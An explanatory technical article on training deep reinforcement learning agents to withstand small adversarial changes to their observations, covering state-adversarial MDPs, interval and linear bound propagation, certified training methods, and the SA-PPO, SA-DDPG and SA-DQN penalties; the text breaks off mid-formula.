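# Verified training and adversarial training for robust deep reinforcement learning agents

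## Agents that act on altered observations

Verified training and adversarial training are two ways of preparing a deep reinforcement learning agent for observations that are slightly wrong. The errors may come from a noisy sensor or from an attacker. In verified training, the training loss includes guaranteed bounds on the neural network's outputs over every allowed error. In adversarial training, an attack alters the agent's observations while it learns. Neither method by itself guarantees that the agent will be robust.

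Small errors in an agent's observations can make it fail completely. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested an ordinary agent that won its games of Atari Pong by the full 21 points. Under an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, the agent lost by 21 points.

### States, actions and rewards

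At each step, a reinforcement learning agent picks an action a based on the environment's current state s. It then receives a number called the reward, and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). This setup is called a Markov decision process (MDP) because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A policy is deterministic if it puts all the probability on one action in each state, and stochastic if it spreads the probability over several.

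The return is the total reward of an episode. Theoretical work mostly uses a discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward.

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network determines the agent's actions. When there are only a few possible actions, like the joystick moves of an Atari game, a common design is the deep Q-network (DQN). For each action it estimates Q(s, a), the return if the agent takes that action now and the best ones afterwards, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the reward just collected plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. When the actions are continuous, like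 the joint forces of the simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, a policy network outputs the action directly, as in deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), or outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution from which the agent draws the action, as in the usual form of proximal policy optimization (PPO). An attacker can change a DQN agent's action at a given step only by making a wrong action's Q-value higher than the right one's. With a policy network, almost any change to the observation shifts the action somewhat, so the attack's effect depends on the size of that shift.

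An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. Researchers described such inputs for image classifiers in 2013, and Huang and colleagues applied the idea to Atari-playing agents in 2017.

The literature measures the size of a change to an observation in two ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry in the change, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker move every entry of the observation by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the change's ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so an ℓ2 budget limits the combined change across all entries. When an observation has many entries, the same ε therefore allows much larger changes under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. For example, the simulated Humanoid robot has 376 numbers in its state, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.075 × √376, or about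 1.45.

### An attacker between the environment and the agent

Zhang and colleagues formalize the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). This is an MDP with an added attacker ν, which replaces the true state s with an altered one, ν(s), before the agent sees it. The agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), but the reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state s. For example, a car with a faulty GPS reading can hit a wall because it plans its route from the wrong position. The attacker may alter the observation at every step but must choose ν(s) from a set B(s) of allowed observations. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, B(s) is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around s.

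The older theory of partially observable MDPs does not cover adversarially altered observations because it assumes fixed observation probabilities for each state, whereas an adversary chooses the observation after studying the policy.

If the policy is fixed, finding the strongest attacker turns out to be a familiar problem. From the attacker's side, the agent is just another part of the environment. The attacker's "action" is the observation to show, and the attacker's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. That is an ordinary MDP, and a finite discounted MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a strongest attacker exists and needs neither randomness nor memory. The value of each state under that attacker satisfies

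V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where R is the reward. Start with any guess for V, apply the right-hand side again and again, and the error shrinks by at least a factor γ each time. The catch is the cost. Every pass goes through all states and, for each state, all the allowed observations. This is easy for a toy problem and hopeless for game frames, which is why the worst-case return of a practical agent is seldom known.

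### A three-state example

The appendix to the same paper contains a toy problem small enough to solve by hand. There are three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions, which amount to "stay" and "move on" (S1 to S2, S2 to S3, S3 back to S1). Moving on pays 1 in S1 and nothing elsewhere. Staying pays 1 in S2 and S3 and nothing in S1. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show any state in place of any other. (The appendix's printed list of transition probabilities muddles the two actions in S2 and S3, but its list of rewards and all its worked values fit the rules just given.)

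Without an attacker, the best policy is to leave S1 and then stay put. It collects a reward of 1 at every step and has a value of 100 from every state. Suppose an attacker shows the agent S2 whenever it is in S1, and S1 whenever it is in S2 or S3. The agent then stays in S1 and moves when it is in S2 or S3, so it never receives any reward.

An agent that ignores the observation and chooses its action by flipping a fair coin receives an average reward of 0.5 per step, since exactly one action is rewarded in each state. Its value is therefore 0.5/0.01 = 50, half of the optimum. The attacker cannot lower this value by altering observations, because the agent doesn't use them.

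| Policy | Value from S1, S2, S3 without attack | Value from S1, S2, S3 under the worst attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Always stay | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always move | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 everywhere | 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 everywhere | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 | 60.7, 65.9, 63.4 |
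| Stay with probability 0.99 everywhere | 42.8, 85.1, 71.1 | 42.8, 85.1, 71.1 |

The first four rows agree with the appendix. The last two are additional calculations using the same rules, and they show that staying with probability 0.9 is a better random policy than the fair coin from every state.

This example has eight deterministic policies. Six of them stay in some states and move in others, and all six have value 0 because the attacker can induce whichever action earns no reward by showing the agent a state that triggers it. The other two are always staying, which has value 0 from S1, and always moving, which achieves about a third of the optimal value. Neither is as good as the coin-flip policy in all three states, so the best policy may have to be random. The attacker can exploit any difference in behaviour between two states that it can swap. Randomness limits this because no observation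 makes the agent certain to take the wrong action.

Even with random policies allowed, no policy here is at least as good as every other from every state, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one. Such a policy would have to match the 100 that always staying earns from S2 and S3, so it would have to stay in both with certainty. It would also have to stay on seeing S1, because otherwise the attacker could show S1 to an agent in S2 and sometimes get it to move. Only always staying meets these conditions, and it earns 0 from S1, where the coin earns 50. The last two rows of the table show the trade-off, as going from 0.9 to 0.99 gains about 19 from S2 and loses about 18 from S1.

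The result is specific to attacks on the agent's observations. In a robust MDP, the agent observes the true state, and the uncertainty is in how the environment responds, for example because a robot's mass or friction may vary. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves that, when rewards are bounded, a robust MDP does have a deterministic policy that is optimal in the worst case. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) gives a counterexample of the same kind for games with several agents and altered observations.

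The theorem rules out a policy that is best from every state at once. In one respect, this should worry developers less than the theorem suggests, because once they fix where episodes start, the worst-case return is a single number that ranks all policies. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) sets up the problem this way.

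Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, argue that states where an allowed perturbation leads to a state with a different optimal action hardly occur in practice. They assume there are none. Under that assumption, the ordinary optimal policy is deterministic, best from every state, and loses no reward to the attacker. They prove that violations can only occur close to states where actions tie for best or where the optimal Q-function is discontinuous. They also show game frames in which an attack makes the network choose a wrong action although the right action has not changed.

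This assumption is demanding if it must hold for every state. If any two states are linked by a chain of states, each within ε of the next, the same action must be optimal in all of them. The assumption is much easier to believe for game frames, where meaningfully different images are further apart than 1/255 per pixel, than for a robot's position sensors. It fails in a gridworld from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The agent looks up its action in a table, so there is no neural network to fool. It reaches its target easily until an attacker reports its position as one of the four neighbouring cells, and then it repeatedly runs into a trap.

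An agent can therefore fail because its network overreacts to irrelevant changes, or because its policy would go wrong even with a perfect network. Memory can help with the policy. In the gridworld, an agent that uses its past observations and actions finds a safe route under the same attack. The non-existence result above covers only policies that use the current observation alone.

### What an attack can show and what a proof can show

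Four kinds of return come up whenever somebody evaluates such an agent. The natural return is what it collects when nobody alters its observations. The attacked return is what it collects under one particular attack. The worst-case return is the lowest expected return that any attacker within the budget could cause. A certified return is a proven lower bound on what it collects under every such attack, and some proofs hold only with a stated confidence, such as 99%. For the same agent, budget and starting conditions, and with all returns taken as expectations,

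certified return ≤ worst-case return ≤ attacked return

The left-hand inequality is what "proven lower bound" means. The right-hand one holds because the worst case is a minimum over all attackers, including the one that somebody happened to try. The worst-case return is also at most the natural return, since the attacker may leave the observations alone. (An attacked return can exceed the natural one. A clumsy attack may help the agent by accident, and an average over 50 episodes has sampling error in any case.)

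An attack can show that an agent is not robust, but a failed attack cannot show that it is. Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked an ordinary PPO agent on the simulated Walker2d robot. Without an attack, the agent's return was about 4,620. An attack guided by the agent's own value estimates reduced the return to 4,589, and one that pushed the action as far as possible from its normal setting reduced it to 4,469. Judged by these two attacks alone, the agent would have seemed robust. A third attack, with the same budget of 0.05, first learned its own estimate of what each action was worth to the agent and reduced the return to 914. Even 914 is only an upper bound on the agent's worst-case return, because a stronger attack might lower it further.

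Proofs can underestimate an agent's worst-case return, whereas attacks can overestimate it. A certified return of zero may mean that the agent is fragile, or only that the proof method was crude. The worst-case return lies between the certified return and the return under a strong attack, so when these two are close, it is known accurately enough for practical purposes.

Certifying an agent's return is difficult. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues considered it impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks because the dynamics and rewards are too complex. In *CROP* (2021), Wu, Li and colleagues derived lower bounds on total reward over a finite number of steps, under an ℓ2 budget, for policies smoothed with random noise. They also certified single actions, which is a weaker guarantee that no allowed change to the observation alters the agent's action in a given state.

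### Two families of training, and the word "certified"

Verified training first computes bounds that contain every output the network could produce for any observation in B(s), though these bounds may be much too loose. The training loss then penalises anything bad the bounds allow, such as an overlap that would let a wrong action overtake the right one. A theorem in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper motivates one version of this by limiting the loss of return under attack in terms of how much the policy's action probabilities can change. Because the bounds are computed from the network itself, the agent can keep learning from ordinary, unattacked experience.

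In adversarial training, an attack searches for a harmful observation and the agent trains on whatever the attack finds. This doesn't bound the network's outputs over all allowed alterations, so the result depends on how good the search is. The attack may take a few steps along the network's gradient, or it may be a second reinforcement learning agent, which has to gather its own experience, so training takes more computation.

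Andam and colleagues instead divide the field into methods that add a penalty to the loss and methods that train on attacked episodes. This division does not match the one between verified and adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained agents with the same penalty in two ways. One used guaranteed bounds, which makes it verified training by the definitions above, and the other used a gradient search for the worst observation, which makes it adversarial training. The distinction between bounds and search is more useful for anyone who wants to prove something about the agent later.

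Many authors call verified training "certified training" or a "certified defense", which can suggest a guarantee that the training doesn't provide. The loss contains bounds only for observations that came up during training, and nothing ensures that the bounds will be good enough in the states the agent meets afterwards. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) train agents on such bounds with their method, RADIAL, but call the name "certified defense" misleading because the training provides no certificate on unseen data. Wu and colleagues likewise list RADIAL among the "empirical defenses", and run a separate certification procedure on the finished agents to find out what can be proved about them.

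## Bounding a policy network's outputs

Verified training and the certificates computed after it both need guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs. For a DQN, these bounds are mainly used to check whether the chosen action's Q-value stays above all the others. This check involves only the network, not the environment, so developers can use standard verification software for it, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They also note that the exact problem is NP-hard, and exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods give looser bounds.

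### Interval bound propagation

A typical network alternates linear layers with nonlinear steps. A linear layer computes Wx + b from its input x, a weight matrix W and a bias b. The nonlinear step is usually the ReLU, max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from the limits x − ε and x + ε for each entry x of the observation. To carry such limits through a linear layer, IBP writes them as a midpoint μ and a radius r, and computes

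μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. (A negative weight swaps the upper and lower limits, but it doesn't narrow the range.) The new limits are l = μ′ − r′ and u = μ′ + r′. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output lies between max(l, 0) and max(u, 0), and these limits enter the next linear layer. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network, according to Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

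Take an agent that observes a single number, x = 0.5, and has two actions with values

Q1 = ReLU(2x − 0.5) and Q2 = ReLU(2x − 0.6)

At x = 0.5, the network chooses action 1 because Q1 is 0.5 and Q2 is 0.4. Suppose ε = 0.1. The linear parts double the radius from 0.1 to 0.2, so Q1 lies in [0.3, 0.7] and Q2 in [0.2, 0.6]. These intervals overlap, so they can't prove which action the network chooses. Yet Q1 exceeds Q2 by exactly 0.1 for every x between 0.4 and 0.6. The intervals overlap because each is computed separately, so comparing them can pair Q1 at x = 0.4 with Q2 at x = 0.6.

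Intervals certify the action only if 0.5 − 2ε is greater than 0.4 + 2ε, which means ε < 0.025. Action 1 actually has the higher value until x falls to 0.25, where both values are zero, so the action is safe for any ε below 0.25. This is ten times the limit certified using intervals.

Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this loss in the network's last layer. They subtract one output's weights from the other's and bound the difference directly, instead of bounding each output and then comparing the bounds. If Q1 = h and Q2 = h − 0.1 for some shared hidden value h, this gives the correct difference of 0.1 however uncertain h is. It doesn't help in the worked example, because IBP has already lost the shared dependence on x in the first layer.

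### Linear relaxations

Convex relaxations such as CROWN bound each value with linear functions of the input x instead of fixed numbers, so the bounds still depend on x. The auto_LiRPA library does this for any function built from supported operations. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure.

Linear layers need no approximation. Nor does a ReLU whose input has limits l and u on the same side of zero, since it then outputs either its input or zero throughout. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is "undecided", and two straight lines enclose it:

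αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line. CROWN sets α to 1 if u is greater than −l, and to 0 otherwise.

The calculation then runs backwards from the quantity of interest, such as Q1 − Q2. To get a lower bound, it replaces each undecided ReLU with the lower line if the ReLU counts positively towards that quantity, and with the upper line if it counts negatively. It then substitutes the formula for the preceding linear layer, and repeats until only the observation is left:

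Q1 − Q2 ≥ a·x + d for every allowed x

Over an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, the smallest value of the right-hand side is a·x₀ + d − εΣ|aᵢ|. For an ℓ2 ball, the ℓ2 norm of a replaces the sum. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. However, the lines enclosing each ReLU depend on bounds on its input, and getting tight bounds means running the procedure for the inner layers too.

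In the worked example with ε = 0.1, both ReLUs are always active, so the bound is (2x − 0.5) − (2x − 0.6) = 0.1, which is exact. The table gives lower bounds on Q1 − Q2 for several perturbation budgets, using CROWN's choice of α, and a positive bound certifies the action.

| ε | Limit from intervals | Limit from linear relaxation | True minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
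| 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.22 | −0.78 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0 |

At ε = 0.22, Q2's ReLU is undecided but the linear bound is still exact. At ε = 0.30, both ReLUs are undecided and the bound is too low.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can tighten a loose bound by splitting the set of allowed observations and bounding each piece separately. Suppose the network adds a constant 0.05 to Q1, which keeps action 1 ahead by at least 0.05, and let ε = 0.4, so that x ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. CROWN's lower limit on Q1 − Q2 is then −0.25. The best possible α raises it only to −0.175, so linear relaxation cannot certify action 1, even though it is safe.

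We can now split the range at 0.5. In the upper half, both ReLUs are active and the difference is exactly 0.15. The lower half remains unproven, so we split it again at 0.3. From 0.3 to 0.5, the difference is again 0.15. From 0.1 to 0.3, Q2 is zero and Q1 is at least 0.05. This certifies all three pieces, and therefore the action.

The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN uses this principle and can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It typically starts with an attack, since a single harmful observation is enough to show that the action is unsafe. If the attack fails, it tries one round of linear bounds before it starts to split. A common rule is to split the observation along the entry i with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), because changes in that entry affect the linear bound most. If time runs out, the verifier returns "unknown", meaning it has not determined whether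 the action is safe.

Splitting can require a huge amount of computation. An Atari agent's observation usually consists of four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and dividing each number's range in two would produce 2^28,224 pieces. Verifiers can instead split on undecided ReLUs, treating positive and negative inputs to each ReLU as separate cases, but the number of cases still grows exponentially in the worst case.

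### Why ordinary training defeats the bounds

IBP is exact for a single linear layer. With two layers, it multiplies |W₂| by |W₁|, so it adds effects that would partly cancel in the product W₂W₁. In the worked example, x affects Q1 − Q2 with weight +2 through one ReLU and −2 through the other. These effects cancel when both ReLUs are active, but IBP adds their magnitudes to get 4.

The error compounds in larger networks. With random Gaussian weights, 512 units per layer and no ReLUs, a short calculation gives intervals about 18 times too wide after two layers, and each further layer multiplies the error by about 18. Ordinary training does not discourage such cancellation, because its loss depends only on the outputs at the training points. Linear relaxations preserve the cancellation but lose accuracy at every undecided ReLU.

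Even exact solvers can fail to give useful bounds for such networks. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1. They tested one network trained on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps to increase the loss while staying within the budget. This network misclassified 1.34% of test images under a strong PGD attack, but the solver could not prove a useful bound on its error. A network trained with IBP misclassified 2.11% under attack, and the solver proved that no attack within the budget could push its error above 2.23%.

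Gowal and colleagues' training loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a second loss computed from the worst outputs the intervals allow. For an image classifier, these are the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all the others. ε starts at 0 and increases slowly, because starting at its full value makes training unstable.

The optimizer can lower the second term by narrowing the intervals or by moving the outputs further apart. In the worked example with ε = 0.1, it could cut the weight on x from 2 to below 0.5, or widen the gap between the actions from 0.1 to above 0.4. Either change would let plain intervals certify the action. But the smaller weight also makes the Q-values less than a quarter as sensitive to x, which is harmful if the agent needs the information in x. This is one reason verified training can reduce ordinary performance.

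After such training, the crude bounds become surprisingly accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, intervals alone gave a proven error of at most 68.44% at ε = 8/255, and the far slower solver only lowered this to 67.96%. The difference was larger at 2/255, with 55.88% from intervals and 49.98% from the solver. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) reports that training on PGD attacks hardly tightens the bounds.

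### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks, which is surprising if loose bounds force a network to become less sensitive than it needs to be. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) document this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They measured the tightness of several relaxations by how many images each could certify on an ordinarily trained MNIST network across a range of perturbation budgets. They then trained the same network design with each relaxation and measured the share of images certified at ε = 0.3.

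| Relaxation used in training | Tightness score (higher is tighter) | Images certified after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (intervals inside, CROWN at the last layer) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

A perfect optimizer would not produce this result, at least for hBox and IBP. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so the best network for IBP is at least as certifiable with hBox. Jovanović and colleagues point out that the optimizer must be failing to find the good networks.

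They trace the failure to two properties of the loss, discontinuity and sensitivity. Suppose a ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1. CROWN then uses the lower line with slope 0, and the ReLU's lower limit is 0. If a tiny change in a weight raises the upper end to 1.001, CROWN switches to slope 1, and the lower limit drops to −1. A gradient computed before the jump does not reflect it. The hBox and CROWN-IBP losses are also discontinuous. Sensitivity means that the loss can bend sharply as the weights change, so a gradient is a poor guide to even a moderate step. IBP's loss is continuous and much less sensitive.

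Attempts to fix the tighter relaxations had limited success because improving one property often made another worse. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) keeps the relaxation unchanged and smooths the loss. The paradox thus applies to training, and a tighter relaxation is still the better choice for certifying a finished network.

### Bounding only part of the perturbation set

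*Certified Training: Small Boxes are All You Need* (2022) introduced SABR, which uses an attack to find a harmful point within the budget and then applies IBP only to a small box around that point. SABR is equivalent to adversarial training when the box has radius zero and to ordinary IBP training when the box is as large as the budget.

In the worked example, a box of radius 0.02 keeps the two Q-value intervals apart even though the full budget is 0.1. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't require flattening the Q-values, and the action is in fact safe over the whole budget. However, the loss no longer bounds the worst case, since a harmful observation may lie outside the small box.

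*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* supports this explanation for SABR's success. In its experiments, the size of the propagated box largely determined how tight the bounds became, and the extreme tightness that full IBP training produces was generally unnecessary for robustness. A related method, MTL-IBP, instead uses a weighted average of the full IBP loss and the loss on attacked inputs.

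Recent evaluations suggest that progress has been smaller than the original papers implied. Mao et al. (2025) tuned the methods systematically for their CTBench benchmark and found that all reached about the same certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the larger perturbation budget of 8/255. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP equal tuning budgets and mapped the best combinations of natural and certified accuracy that each could reach. They also found the methods broadly comparable at 8/255, with plain IBP among the best where natural accuracy mattered most. At 2/255, the newer methods performed better, with SABR generally ahead on natural accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly ahead on certified accuracy.

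Published figures in this field are also somewhat too high because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results were worse in every case.

All four methods are forms of certified training, so comparing them does not show how far certified training still trails adversarial training. In 2018 the gap was very large. On a reduced version of ImageNet with a budget of 1/255, Gowal and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error of 51.5% on unaltered images and 70.0% under attack. Their IBP network had an error of 84.0% on unaltered images. Its error under any attack within the budget was proven to be at most 93.9%, while the adversarially trained network had no proven limit. Kaulen and colleagues still describe certified networks as generally far less accurate on clean data than conventionally trained ones,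 and find only marginal progress at larger budgets since IBP training began.

### What carries over to agents

Putting interval bounds into the training loss works for reinforcement learning. Oikarinen and colleagues used interval bound propagation (IBP) to train agents on Atari games, MuJoCo and ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They chose IBP because it takes little compute, and noted that other differentiable bounds could replace it.

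All the evidence above for the paradox and for small boxes comes from image classifiers. The paradox could well affect agents too, since the jumps in CROWN's loss come from the relaxation, not the images. But experiments on agents are needed to find which relaxation trains the best agent. A classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled images, whereas an agent's training data change with its policy, and the agent must also work out which of its past actions earned a reward.

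Bounds are usually too loose to be useful on ordinarily trained networks, but small policy networks are a partial exception. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), linear bounds worked on an ordinarily trained DQN with two layers of 64 units. The agent had to avoid another moving agent, whose two coordinates were the only uncertain inputs. At each step it took the action with the highest guaranteed minimum Q-value. For small perturbation budgets, the bounds were close to the true range of Q-values. For a large budget, they were loose. One action had a guaranteed minimum of 0.16, while its lowest sampled value was 0.3.

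Everett and colleagues also tried a slower, tighter relaxation, which led to the same action as the looser one on more than 99% of steps for budgets below 0.1. Tightness matters less here than for a certificate, because the agent only needs the bounds to rank its actions correctly. They didn't use relaxations for Atari Pong, where the network and observations were much larger. The attacker could only shift the ball down by a few whole pixels, so the agent evaluated every possible position.

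## Training on bounds so that the chosen action stays the same

An attacker who can only alter observations can lower an agent's reward only by changing its actions. The most direct way to use output bounds in training is therefore to penalise the agent to the extent that the bounds allow its action to change. This penalty does not depend on whether a different action would lower the reward or whether the original action was good.

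### How much return a small change in the policy can cost

An agent whose action probabilities barely move under attack should lose little return, and Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this. They measure the movement by the total variation distance D_TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. If an agent picks its two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 on the true state, and 0.6 and 0.4 on an altered one, the distance is 0.1. It reaches 1 when the two sets have no action in common. For any policy π,

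max over s of [V(s) − V_wc(s)] ≤ α × max over s and over ŝ in B(s) of D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where V(s) is the value of state s without an attack and V_wc(s) is its value under the strongest attacker. Zhang and colleagues give the constant as

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|

where max|R| is the largest absolute reward in the environment.

This constant is slightly too small. Andam and colleagues rederive it as 2 max|R|/(1 − γ)². Their proof splits the lost return into two parts. Per unit of D_TV, the agent loses up to 2 max|R|/(1 − γ) by taking worse actions in the states it would have visited anyway, and up to another 2γ max|R|/(1 − γ)² by ending up in different states. The original formula lacks the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the first part.

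Andam and colleagues call the error minor, which is true for typical discount factors. At γ = 0.99 with rewards of at most 1, the correction only raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000. With heavier discounting, though, the original inequality can fail. Suppose γ = 0.5 and one state gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent takes action A. Action B gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state that gives −1 per step forever. The agent always takes A unless an attacker shows it the bad state, in which case it takes B with probability 0.1. The attack lowers the agent's value from 2 to about 1.27, a loss of 0.73. This exceeds the 0.6 allowed by the original constant of 6 but not the 0.8 allowed by the corrected constant of 8.

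Even when correct, the bound is very weak. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no agent can collect more than 100, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 100. With a constant of 20,000, the bound reaches 100 once the action probabilities can change by 0.005, and it is uninformative for larger changes. To guarantee that an attack reduces the return by at most a tenth of its maximum, the change would have to stay below 0.0005 in every state.

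Two simple environments show where the weakness comes from. In both, the right action gives a reward of 1 and a wrong one gives 0. A mistake has no further effect in the first environment but ends all future reward in the second. The agent always acts correctly without an attack, and the attacker can make it err with probability d at each step.

| Change d | Loss, forgiving environment | Loss, unforgiving environment | Bound on the loss |
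| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 20 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 84.0 | 1,000 |

For small changes, the bound is only about twice the true loss in the unforgiving environment. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward would remove even that factor of two. It halves max|R|, which lowers the constant to 10,000, and leaves the difference between any two policies unchanged. In the forgiving environment, the bound is 200 times too high. The constant has to cover the worst environment that fits the description, so nobody can improve it much without using knowledge of the specific environment.

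For a deterministic agent such as a DQN, D_TV is either 0 or 1. If an allowed observation changes the action in even one state, the bound is 20,000. If none does, the agent loses nothing, which is clear without the theorem.

The inequality is also hard to use in practice as a certificate, because its right-hand side contains a maximum over all states, and nobody can check every state of a game or a simulated robot. Andam and colleagues prove a version that uses an average over the states the unattacked agent visits. This average is easier to estimate from ordinary episodes and closer to what training programs compute, but the constant is still 2 max|R|/(1 − γ)². The theorem gives a reason to train for stable actions, but it doesn't certify any realistic agent.

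### From the theorem to penalties

Zhang and colleagues turn the theorem into an extra term in the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + κ × penalty

The weight κ sets how much stability matters compared with reward. The penalty sums the changes over the states in a batch of experience, because the theorem's maximum over all states is infeasible to compute. It also requires finding the worst allowed observation for each state in the batch, which is a hard search problem.

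For PPO, the policy draws its action from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(s). The total variation distance is awkward to compute for most distributions, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far two distributions differ. A standard inequality guarantees that D_TV ≤ √(KL/2). When the covariance matrix Σ doesn't depend on the state, the KL divergence reduces to half a weighted squared distance between the means. This gives the penalty of their method SA-PPO:

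½ Σ_s max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The factor Σ⁻¹ increases the penalty for a given shift of the mean when the policy has little randomness. This is sensible because a shift of 0.1 hardly alters a distribution with standard deviation 1, but moves one with standard deviation 0.02 so far that it barely overlaps the original.

The inner maximum is hard to find with ordinary gradient methods. At ŝ = s, the squared distance and its gradient are both zero, so a search that starts from the true observation has no direction to move in. Zhang and colleagues either use a noisy gradient search or, in the verified version of SA-PPO, replace the maximum with an upper bound from a convex relaxation.

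The upper bound for one action dimension is easy to compute from the relaxation's lower and upper limits on the mean. Suppose the mean is 0.2 on the true state, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.35 for every allowed observation. The mean can then differ from 0.2 by at most 0.15, so the penalty is at most ½ × 0.15²/0.5² = 0.045. The optimizer lowers this bound by adjusting the network's weights so that the limits move closer to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues compute such bounds with auto_LiRPA.

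In the same example, the penalty leaves the bound on D_TV far too loose for the theorem to be useful. A KL divergence of at most 0.045 limits D_TV to √0.0225 = 0.15, which is 30 times the value of 0.005 at which the theorem's bound becomes vacuous for γ = 0.99. Using the KL divergence to limit D_TV to 0.005 would require the mean to move by at most 1% of the standard deviation, or 0.005 in the example.

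Zhang and colleagues go too far when they write that, because they minimise an upper bound, the original penalty "is guaranteed to be minimized". At any stage of training, the true penalty on the batch cannot exceed the computed bound, so a small bound proves that the true penalty is small there. But the network with the lowest bound need not have the lowest true penalty. When a relaxation is loose, the optimizer may lower the bound by removing changes of action that no real observation could cause.

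### Deterministic policies

DDPG outputs a single action, so any shift, however tiny, gives D_TV = 1. Zhang and colleagues get round this by imagining that the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its action. The two noisy distributions overlap, and for small shifts their distance is proportional to d/σ, where d is the ℓ2 distance between the two actions. The SA-DDPG penalty is therefore

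√(2/π) × (1/σ) × Σ_s max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂

With the usual definition of total variation, the factor should be half as large, but κ absorbs any constant. Training only has to keep the largest shift small, without adding the noise. Unlike SA-PPO's penalty, this one grows in proportion to the shift rather than its square, so it still has a noticeable effect on shifts that are already small.

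A DQN needs a different approach, because a distance that jumps between 0 and 1 gives an optimizer nothing to follow. SA-DQN uses the Q-values themselves. Let a* be the action with the highest Q-value on the true state. The penalty for that state is

max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c }

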